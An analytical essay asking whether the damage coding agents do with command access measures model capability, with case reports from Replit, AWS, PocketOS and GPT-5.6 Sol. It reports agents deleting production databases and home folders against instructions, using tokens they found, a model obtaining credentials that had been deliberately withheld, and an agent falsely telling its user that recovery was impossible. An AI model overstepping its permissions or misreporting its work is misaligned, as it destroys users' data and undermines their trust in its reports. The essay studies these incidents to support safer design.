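# Does the damage a language model does with command access show how capable it is?

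## The claim, the opposing view, and how an agent comes to run commands

In late April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company that sells software to rental firms, ran into a problem with its login details. The agent took an access key from an unrelated file and sent the company's hosting provider a single request that deleted the live database and the backups on the same storage volume. Techzine and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) both describe the incident.

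An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it. Since 2025, users of such agents have reported losing company databases, personal folders and months of work. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that had reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

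Some people think the scale of the damage in these accidents shows how powerful the models have become. Others think it shows only what somebody allowed the model to access and how well they built the system around it. Still others see incompetence, or a habit of doing more than the user asked. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what physically happens when a model "deletes" something.

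### From text to executed command

A terminal is a window in which a person types instructions to a computer instead of clicking on icons. A program called a shell reads each line and carries it out. The line `ls *.py` lists the files in the current folder whose names end in ".py". The command `rm` deletes files without moving them to the trash. With the option `-rf`, it deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking first. A command that deletes a folder of old drafts may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes all of a person's files.

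A language model can do none of this on its own, because it only produces text. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect Claude models to Bash, a widely used shell, states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself." The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools that includes the shell. Instead of answering, the model may reply with a small structured block that names the tool and gives a command such as `ls *.py`. The program passes that command to a shell on the computer and sends the output back to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this exchange as a loop, in which the model continues after receiving the result.

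Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the program surrounding the model, which engineers call the harness, adds the latest output to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop stops only when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request, and one instruction from the user can set off hundreds of commands before then.

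The model gets all its information about the machine as text: the user's instructions, file listings, error messages, and the contents of files it has opened. If nothing in the conversation reveals that a storage volume also holds the backups, the model can look for that information or guess. The shell keeps its state between commands, so a command that changes the current folder determines where the next one acts. Environment variables, which are named values that other commands look up, also persist. One of these, `HOME`, holds the location of the user's personal folder and is involved in one of the accidents below.

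Some tools allow a single narrow action, such as fetching a weather forecast. A shell gives the model arbitrary command execution, which means it can run any command that its account is permitted to run. It can install software, write and run a new program, or contact a remote service. Anthropic's guide gives a harmless example in which three commands install a library, write a short script that fetches a joke from the internet, and run the script.

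### What limits the damage

Every command runs under an account, and the operating system checks what that account may do. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the command. In Anthropic's example, when Claude requests a file that belongs to the administrator, the shell prints "Permission denied", and the harness passes that message back to the model like any other output.

Remote services instead check credentials, which are strings of characters, such as passwords, keys and tokens, that a program presents to prove that it may act. A service usually honours a valid token whoever presents it, so an agent that can open a file containing a token can usually do whatever the token allows. An agent's permissions are everything that its accounts, credentials and settings let it read, change or delete. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong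 action could damage, given those permissions. Their standard advice is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. The PocketOS token violated that rule. According to Techzine, it was intended for a limited function but carried broad rights over the company's hosting.

Software companies also keep separate copies of their systems. The production system is the live one that customers or staff depend on. A staging copy imitates it so that developers can test changes where mistakes do little harm. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production.

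A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can do. OpenAI's documentation for Codex lists three common settings. In the first, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The second, the default for local work, lets it edit files inside the project folder and run routine commands there. The third is called `danger-full-access`, and OpenAI uses the term "full access" when a user combines it with the setting that turns off approval requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the models behind Codex, says that the default sandbox also blocks network access, and that users can approve running a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

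A developer can filter out some dangerous commands before they run. Anthropic's guide includes a sample filter that permits nine commands and is meant to reject symbols that chain commands together. It catches a symbol with spaces around it but misses one that touches the next word. Anthropic calls the filter "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and recommends running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer with nothing valuable on it.

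Many harnesses also show the user each proposed command and wait for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were presumably fine. To test how users respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one ordinary prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated reviewer, itself a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers with none of their own files at stake may well approve commands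 more readily than an engineer at work, but that alone doesn't easily explain why refusals fell during the session. Since August 2026 the automated reviewer has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users can also turn approval off entirely, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

If all of this fails, recovery depends on backups. A destructive action is one that deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard or impossible to undo, and how hard depends largely on what somebody set up beforehand. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly points out that a file permanently deleted from a local disk with no backup is gone, and that the same may be true of a cloud server with no snapshot, a saved copy of its state at one moment. A backup on the same volume as the original is lost if that volume is deleted. PocketOS was lucky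 because its hosting provider, Railway, kept its own disaster backups and told Live Science, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, that it had restored the data.

### Four readings of the same damage

All four readings concern accidental damage, meaning harm that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. Researchers measure instructed harm in security tests where they tell a model to break into something and score how well it does.

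The first reading is that the damage shows how capable a model is, meaning what it can reliably achieve when it tries. The ordinary way to measure capability at the command line is to set tasks. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task in the Terminal-Bench test as consisting of an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, and a script that checks whether the model got the job done. The strong form of the first reading is that a wrecked database is a kind of test result too, and that the more a model destroys, the more capable it must be.

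No named commentator seems to have defended that strong form. The programmer Steve Yegge comes fairly close in a July 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Yegge had given an agent access to production systems, and it wiped a database password and locked the network. Yegge called such agents "extremely powerful tools that can easily go down very wrong paths". But Yegge was warning against running them with permission checks disabled, and did not offer the lost password as proof of their power. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says that as models grow more powerful, the shortcuts they take in safety tests have more severe consequences. Canal is reasoning from power to damage, while the first reading needs an inference from damage to power.

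The inference from damage to capability appears mostly in press coverage. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* called the PocketOS deletion a "terrifying display of autonomous efficiency". The clearest instance is ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), an unsigned summary of a report that an agent had deleted 48,000 files. The summary takes the event to underscore agents' "significant operational capabilities" and divides the number of files by the seconds taken to show how efficient the agent was. The inference is therefore best treated as one that readers are invited to draw, and that many probably do, rather than as anyone's worked-out position.

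On the second reading, the damage shows a lack of capability, because a competent operator would not have deleted the database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor whose database was deleted by an agent from the company Replit in July 2025, told readers that such agents "will get there, but we're not quite there today" (Fortune, 2025). Vanlightly relates that the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier state would be impossible, but he tried anyway and got the data back. Anthropic calls errors of this general sort "honest mistakes", in which the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will reach, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, anticipated the reply that the victim of an incompetent model should buy a better one. "We were running the best model the industry sells," Crane wrote, according to Live Science's *'I violated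 every principle I was given'*.

On the third reading, the problem is propensity, which is how often a model takes a given kind of action when free to do so. Lemkin also used this language, in a post that Hackaday (2025) reproduces, where he wrote that Replit's agent "goes rogue" during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. A year later, the developer Joey Kudish complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished its assigned task and then begun a cleanup he never requested. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Kudish said the model needed to be "toned down". Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, see a pattern that goes back to King Midas, in which the machine does the job it was given in a way its owner never wanted.

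Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the goal but exceeds its authority in pursuing it. In one example from the company's own staff, an engineer asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The definition separates overeagerness from honest mistakes in principle, but the distinction is less clear in practice. Anthropic also attributes to overeagerness a case in which an agent deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a body of code) after misinterpreting an instruction, which sounds much like a mistake.

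The fourth reading focuses on the systems around the model rather than the model itself. The programmer Diallo responded to Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion by asking why a single request could delete the whole production database. If the agent had not sent it, Diallo argued, someone else eventually would have. Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, similarly wrote in response to Lemkin that the deletion "should never be possible", and Replit began separating its customers' development databases from their production ones. Alexey Grigorev, who lost a course platform's database to a Claude Code agent, left the agent as it was and added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

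Few of these people hold only one reading. Crane faulted Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation, but also pointed to earlier reports that Cursor, the coding tool in which the agent ran, had overstepped its users' rules. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, treat overstepping as a property of the model and the harness together, because the harness determines which tools the agent has and how freely it can use them. When several users reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), combined the second reading with the fourth. He said that most of the cases had occurred in full access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review, and that the model had tried to point the `HOME` variable at a temporary folder and then, by "an honest mistake", deleted the real home folder.

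## What would have to be true for damage to measure capability

Damage would measure capability only if more capable models caused more of it because they were more capable. It isn't obvious that GPT-5.6 exercised a capability when it deleted users' home folders after trying to point `HOME` at a temporary folder.

### Ability and trying

Philosophers since at least David Hume have explained ability in terms of trying. On this account, saying that a person can swim a mile means that they would succeed if they tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines capability in language models in roughly the same way: a model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, unless conditions were unfavorable. The word "usually" excludes flukes, such as when a program typing random characters into a shell eventually wipes the disk.

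Whether a model is trying to do something, in this sense, depends on how its output changes when the situation changes, not on whether it has an inner life. A model trying to sort a list of names, for example, will change its answer when somebody adds a name but not when somebody rewords the request. If `HOME` really had pointed at a temporary folder, the model would presumably have written the same deletion command, because nothing in the command depended on the user's files being there. A model trying to destroy those files would have written a different command if they were somewhere else. The model is therefore best described as trying to clear away a temporary folder and failing.

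By deleting the home folder, the model showed that it can write a working command to delete a folder. It would have shown the same capability if the folder had held ten files instead of the 48,000 in the ClawBeat story, because the command is equally short either way and the computer carries it out. The accident was serious because of the folder's contents, which were there before the model started.

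Cases of overeagerness are harder to set aside. An agent may delete something to finish a job despite clear instructions not to. It tried to delete the thing and succeeded, so by the definition it has shown a capability, but how much capability depends on what stood in its way. If a single command was enough, the deletion mostly shows that the agent was willing, since practically any agent that can use a shell could have done the same.

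The definition also makes it hard to read the damage as incompetence. One wrecked database is compatible with a model that handles databases correctly 999 times in 1,000. To show that a model can't look after a database, someone would have to measure how often it fails when it has a fair chance of succeeding. An agent did not have a fair chance if it had no way to discover that a volume also held the backups.

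The account has well-known problems. Someone with a paralysing fear of water might swim well if they tried but be unable to try, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person can swim. A model whose training stopped it from ever attempting a destructive command would raise the same question. Accidental damage doesn't depend on the answer, because the model does act. The difficulty there is that the model wasn't trying to cause the damage.

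### Capability, propensity and access

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues divide a system's capabilities by the access they require. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with whatever access it needed. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the access it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining more access. For instance, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. Sharkey and colleagues treat propensity separately.

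Widening a system's access raises its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability and access "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. If a company gives its agent the production password, the agent can do far more damage than before, even though the model is the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that is capable of using email to communicate but can't do so until somebody connects it to the necessary infrastructure.

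Before the PocketOS deletion, the agent had to find a token in an unrelated file, because the access it needed was not already in its context. Finding the token took little skill, since coding agents routinely open text files and copy strings from them. Most competing agents could therefore have reached the production system too.

Some of the disagreement about damage may come from a looser use of the word "capable". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities in themselves, and treats systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier. That is a reasonable way to decide which systems need the closest scrutiny, but it makes a system more capable by definition once its model is connected to a shell. Someone who uses the word this way can correctly call a destructive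 agent capable without implying that it is skilled.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a capability by how success changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity by how behaviour changes with incentives. A model's success at arithmetic might fall as the numbers get longer. Its willingness to give dangerous advice might depend on whether the user offers a moral justification, or on signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. For an agent with a shell, the incentive to make a forbidden deletion might be that it would unblock a stalled task.

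Models with similar skill can do different amounts of damage. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual turns almost equally well but differed widely in how prone they were to "over-harm". Someone who compared only the harm they did would wrongly infer a gap in skill.

### Five factors in the damage

Expected damage is the average loss per task over a long run of tasks. It is the product of five quantities:

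expected damage per task = r × a × s × L × (1 − b)

Here r is the chance that a damaging action is within the agent's reach during the task, and a is the chance that the agent attempts it if it is. An attempt means issuing the command, whether or not the agent is trying to destroy anything. The chance that the command then works is s, the loss if it works is L, and b is the share of that loss that somebody later recovers.

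Permissions largely determine r, backups largely determine b, and L depends on what the company keeps on its computers. The model mainly affects a, which reflects both propensity and judgement, because an agent may issue a damaging command out of overeagerness or because it has misread the situation. For a plain deletion, s is close to 1 for any agent that can use a shell.

In an invented example, two agents work with a database worth $1,000,000. The weaker agent has restricted access and can reach the database on only 5% of tasks (r = 0.05), and backups recover 90% of any loss (b = 0.9). When it can reach the database, it deletes it 4 times in 1,000 (a = 0.004). The stronger agent deletes it only once in 1,000 (a = 0.001), but its owner has given it full access (r = 1) and kept no backups (b = 0). Deletion always works (s = 1), so the weaker agent causes an average loss of $20 a task and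 the stronger one $1,000.

Judging the agents by their damage would suggest that the stronger one is fifty times as dangerous. The table shows the results when each agent also works in the other's set-up.

| | Restricted set-up (r = 0.05, b = 0.9) | Open set-up (r = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent (a = 0.004) | $20 | $4,000 |
| Stronger agent (a = 0.001) | $5 | $1,000 |

In either set-up, the weaker agent does four times as much damage as the stronger one. Either agent does 200 times as much damage in the open set-up as in the restricted one. The difference between $20 and $1,000 therefore comes mostly from the set-ups the two owners chose.

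The $1,000 is also an average. On each task, the stronger agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing a million dollars' worth of damage, and otherwise it does none. Over 100 tasks, it has about a 10% chance of deleting the database at least once, and over 1,000 tasks about 63%. Two companies could run the same agent with the same permissions for months, and only one of them might lose its database.

### When damage does depend on skill

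Damage is a better measure of capability when causing it takes many steps and every one has to work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the arithmetic for long tasks in general. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps and one that succeeds on 99% are hard to tell apart on a single step, but over twenty steps the first succeeds 12% of the time (0.9^20) and the second 82% (0.99^20).

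By the same formula, a model's chance of finishing falls to one half at ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is about seven for the first model and 69 for the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task that a model has an even chance of finishing about ten times as long.

This arithmetic assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independent of the other steps, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails in practice. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families a list that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

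Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, and the models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The exact powers are therefore only a rough guide, but small differences in reliability do become large ones on long tasks.

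An agent that gets into a protected network through a chain of twenty steps has therefore done something that a less reliable agent usually couldn't, and tests of instructed harm use this difference. In the damage formula, s is now 0.12 for one agent and 0.82 for the other, instead of 1 for both.

For accidents, the same arithmetic gives the opposite result. Suppose both agents do twenty steps of ordinary work, and any slip might hit something valuable. The less reliable agent makes at least one slip in 88% of runs and the more reliable one in 18%. Most slips are harmless, and an agent may notice a mistake in time to fix it. A very weak agent may also get stuck on the third step and never reach the database, which lowers its r. But among agents that can finish the job, greater reliability means fewer opportunities for an accident, even though it also makes an agent better at causing harm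 on request.

### The argument from wider access

Damage could still be indirectly linked to capability. People trust better models with more access and longer tasks, so better models may do more damage even if they are more careful. Anthropic makes this argument in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic says the model is the best-aligned it has released and probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk.

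To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. Such a guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because seasoned guides are hired for harder climbs and can take clients to more remote places. Likewise, a more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a misunderstanding. Its work is often hard for a casual observer to follow, and its users have good reason to give it more access and watch it less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *Claude Mythos* that such a model will probably also "find new and unexpected ways to mess everything up".

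Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with earlier models. Anthropic's staff had also used the model more broadly than its predecessors, often with greater access and less frequent human involvement. Because the model was both more skilled and more widely trusted, we can't tell from the incidents alone how much of the extra damage came from its skill and how much from that trust.

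The argument is that r and L in the formula rise faster than a falls. This happens in the invented example, where the open set-up multiplied the damage by 200 and the stronger agent's caution divided it by only four. To bring its cost in the open set-up down to $20 a task, the stronger agent would have to delete the database only once in 50,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000.

If more capable agents are given more access, damage is some evidence of capability. Suppose two agents do equal numbers of tasks, each in its original set-up, and an outsider hears only that one of them has deleted a database. The weaker agent deletes a database once in 5,000 tasks and the stronger one once in 1,000, so the odds are five to one that the stronger agent did it. If the outsider then learns that both agents had the same access, the odds become four to one that it was the weaker. The deletion is evidence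 of how capable the agent was only because it is evidence of how much access the agent had, so anyone who can check the permissions directly doesn't need it.

It also matters how closely access follows capability in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains evidence on both sides. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps if autonomy depended purely on capability. That isn't conclusive, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. But users also became more permissive with experience. Newer users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

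The figures for different kinds of task fit the mountaineering comparison better. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. But experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were evidently still watching. Access seems to depend on the difficulty of the work, the habits of the user and the quality of the model. An outsider inferring capability from damage would have to allow for all three.

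A more capable model is not necessarily more careful than the one before it. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' general capability was "largely decoupled" from their propensity to act safely under pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour, and reported that the newer model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

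One part of the argument doesn't depend on trust, since a skilled agent can sometimes get access that nobody gave it. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview inspected the memory of running programs and, in several cases, obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. This takes more expertise than opening a text file with a token in it. If an agent did damage with such credentials, the way it got them would be evidence of capability, but that evidence would be just as good if the agent had deleted nothing.

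### Conditions for a valid measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers need to test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to tests of language models. A valid test's results should agree with those of other tests for similar qualities and should not also vary with something unrelated. Ordinary benchmarks often fall short of this standard. According to Voudouris and colleagues, a review of 445 benchmarks found that nearly half were meant to measure something with a contested or missing definition, and that fewer than one in six used any statistical tests to support their comparisons.

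Raw damage does worse, because in the worked example it varies with the agents' permissions and ranks the agents in the wrong order. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate a related mistake with a cup of tea. Someone without a thermometer dips several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into the tea, finds that five of the eight react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. The number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also depend on what the person dipped in. Likewise, total losses across different companies would depend on which companies happened to have accidents and what they had stored.

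Anyone using damage as a measure first has to decide what it measures. A fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, but testing the boxed glass tests the glass and the box together. Likewise, testing an agent in a sandbox tests both the agent and the sandbox. A comparison between models therefore has to run each one in the same harness, with the same permissions, data and backups. It also has to count the tasks on which nothing went wrong, because the rate of damage can't be calculated from the disasters alone.

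Damage can measure an agent's skill at causing harm only if the agent is trying to cause harm, which in practice means somebody has to instruct it to. The harmful tasks also have to be difficult, some more than others. Voudouris and colleagues insist that researchers define difficulty before the test and independently of the results, because otherwise "difficult" just means whatever the models failed at. For a break-in, difficulty might be the number of steps or the number of working defences. The score would then be the hardest version at which the agent usually succeeds. It should not depend on the value of the data, because a valuable database can be easier to delete than a worthless one.

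Accidents can't meet these conditions, but a test built around them could measure other things. A researcher could measure overeagerness by keeping the access fixed and varying how much a forbidden deletion would help with the task, and could measure judgement by varying how much checking it takes to discover that a database is live. Such judgement is fully a capability, since the agent is trying to do its job safely and either succeeds or fails, so more damage in that test would mean less capability.

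The least destructive agent might not be the best one, either. Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a model is most likely to succeed when a propensity lies within an "ideal band", neither too weak nor too strong. They also found that propensities and capabilities together predicted a model's results better than either did alone. An agent that refused every deletion would do no damage but would be useless for clearing a full disk. A test of accidental damage would therefore also have to record how much of its work the agent finished.

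## Case reports of deleted databases and files

The best-documented accidents happened at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, and to two early users of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody held the permissions constant across these accidents or ran a second model for comparison. But the records are detailed enough to consider whether a weaker or stronger model with the same access would have caused the same damage, and whether the same model with less access would have caused less.

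### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze. According to the agent's own account, reproduced in PC Gamer, it "panicked instead of thinking" when database queries came back empty, and ran a destructive command without asking. The command wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

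The agent was working on the development side, but it could also write to the production database. The only safeguard was the freeze, which was just an instruction from Lemkin in the conversation.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses "any database changes". Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent of either making up its answer or not knowing about the recovery options. The wrong answer is better evidence of incompetence than the deletion is, because it didn't depend on the agent's permissions.

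We can't tell whether another model would have kept to the freeze, because press reports generally name Replit's agent but not the model it ran on, and nobody seems to have repeated the session with a different one. The effect of access is clearer, since the same command would have emptied only a development copy if the agent's login had been limited to that copy. Amjad Masad announced the separation of the development and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a "planning-only" mode, in which users can work with the agent without putting live code at risk. In that mode, a freeze presumably no longer depends on the model following instructions.

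### The AWS outage, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the main allegation, that engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people because Amazon had never published its internal report.

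Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role, which is a set of permissions that an account can take on, was set up wrongly. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands. It also says that the event did not affect storage or databases and that no customer enquired about it. The loss was therefore time rather than data, and backups played no part.

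The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who had seen "at least two production outages", both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that it affected AWS at all "entirely false".

Amazon and its anonymous employees mostly answer different questions about the December outage. A role with too many permissions explains how the deletion was possible, but not why anyone attempted it. Amazon didn't say in its statement what command ran or whether Kiro chose it. An engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair first. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to the spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, so somebody either approved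 the deletion or had set Kiro up not to ask, and Amazon hasn't said which.

Narrower permissions would very probably have prevented the outage. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer operating them, and that the engineers in these cases didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This supports its argument about access, although Amazon sells Kiro and so had an obvious reason to prefer that argument. Without the prompt, the command or the name of the model, we can't tell whether a different model would have used a less drastic fix.

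### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives a much fuller account of the PocketOS deletion. Crane says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the login problem in staging was a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used a token the agent had found, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains.

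The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping car-rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect vehicles. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered it from its disaster backups, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, as Abdelwahab explained for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

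Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. Crane reported that a request to Railway's API had deleted a live volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

But Railway had built its API to do that. Only customers who deleted a volume by hand, through the company's website, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the API to protect customers from "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

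Crane and Railway also disagree about whether tokens can be restricted. Crane says every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's website made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both could be right, because Railway's levels limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A staging-only token would presumably have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains. If those were the live domains, even a token limited to that project might have been able to delete the live volume. The 48-hour delay would have saved the data whichever token was used.

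It is harder to say what another model would have done. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A more careful model might have checked which systems used the volume, or asked Crane. A much weaker model might not have worked out how to call Railway's API, although the deletion took only one short request.

There is some evidence that agents other than Opus 4.6 also tend to delete and start again. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, describes asking Railway's own built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The customer says that it deleted the database and the disk that held the data, then set up an empty database in its place. Abdelwahab says that this agent asks the user to review all destructive operations, so the customer may have approved the change without understanding it. Kiro allegedly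 did the same at Amazon. Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible way to fix a test system, which may be why agents try it, but it is disastrous on a live database, so an agent has to distinguish between the two.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might take actions its users had not asked for. On 10 July, Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He was using Codex in a mode called Ultra, in which the main agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) describes how a sub-agent assigned to review the work got the value of `HOME` wrong during a cleanup and ran `rm -rf` on Shumer's home folder. Shumer stopped the command before it finished. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, adds that OpenAI had invited him to try the mode and that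 the session had been running for an hour and 21 minutes.

Three days later, a developer named Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Lemos had asked the model for seed data, which is sample data for testing. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests and then began a cleanup that emptied the users table and every table that depended on it. The project's settings should have directed the tests to a test database, but they contained the address of the live one. "This has never happened to me before with any other model," Lemos wrote, as it-daily reports. Hyrax says the database belonged to a side project.

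OpenAI's explanation about the `HOME` variable fits Shumer's case but not Lemos's, because Lemos's database had nothing to do with `HOME`. In the statement that Willison reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" happened this way, which allows for other causes. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported this as "almost always".

Once the live database's address was in the settings, any model that ran those tests and cleaned up after them would probably have emptied it, and so would Lemos if he had done the same by hand. But the model decided to run the tests when Lemos had asked only for data. That could explain why no earlier model had caused him trouble, if the others had simply written the data and stopped. Running the tests might count as diligence, since a careful programmer often tests new data before handing it over. If more capable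 models test their work more often, they will cause more accidents of this kind, and the damage would then be indirectly connected to capability. Lemos's case alone can't show whether more capable models do test more often.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented both losses. Shumer's home folder was outside the project, and Lemos's database was on servers run by Neon, a cloud provider, so in Codex's default sandbox the agent would have needed approval before changing either. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approval prompts in place. Users might still have approved the commands, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

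Neither entry in the AI Incident Database mentions backups or records whether Shumer or Lemos recovered anything. This information matters because backups can reverse the damage, and Joey Kudish used his to restore his files. eWeek reports that his main agent gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete path, much the same error that Shumer described, and the sub-agent began deleting files from his home folder.

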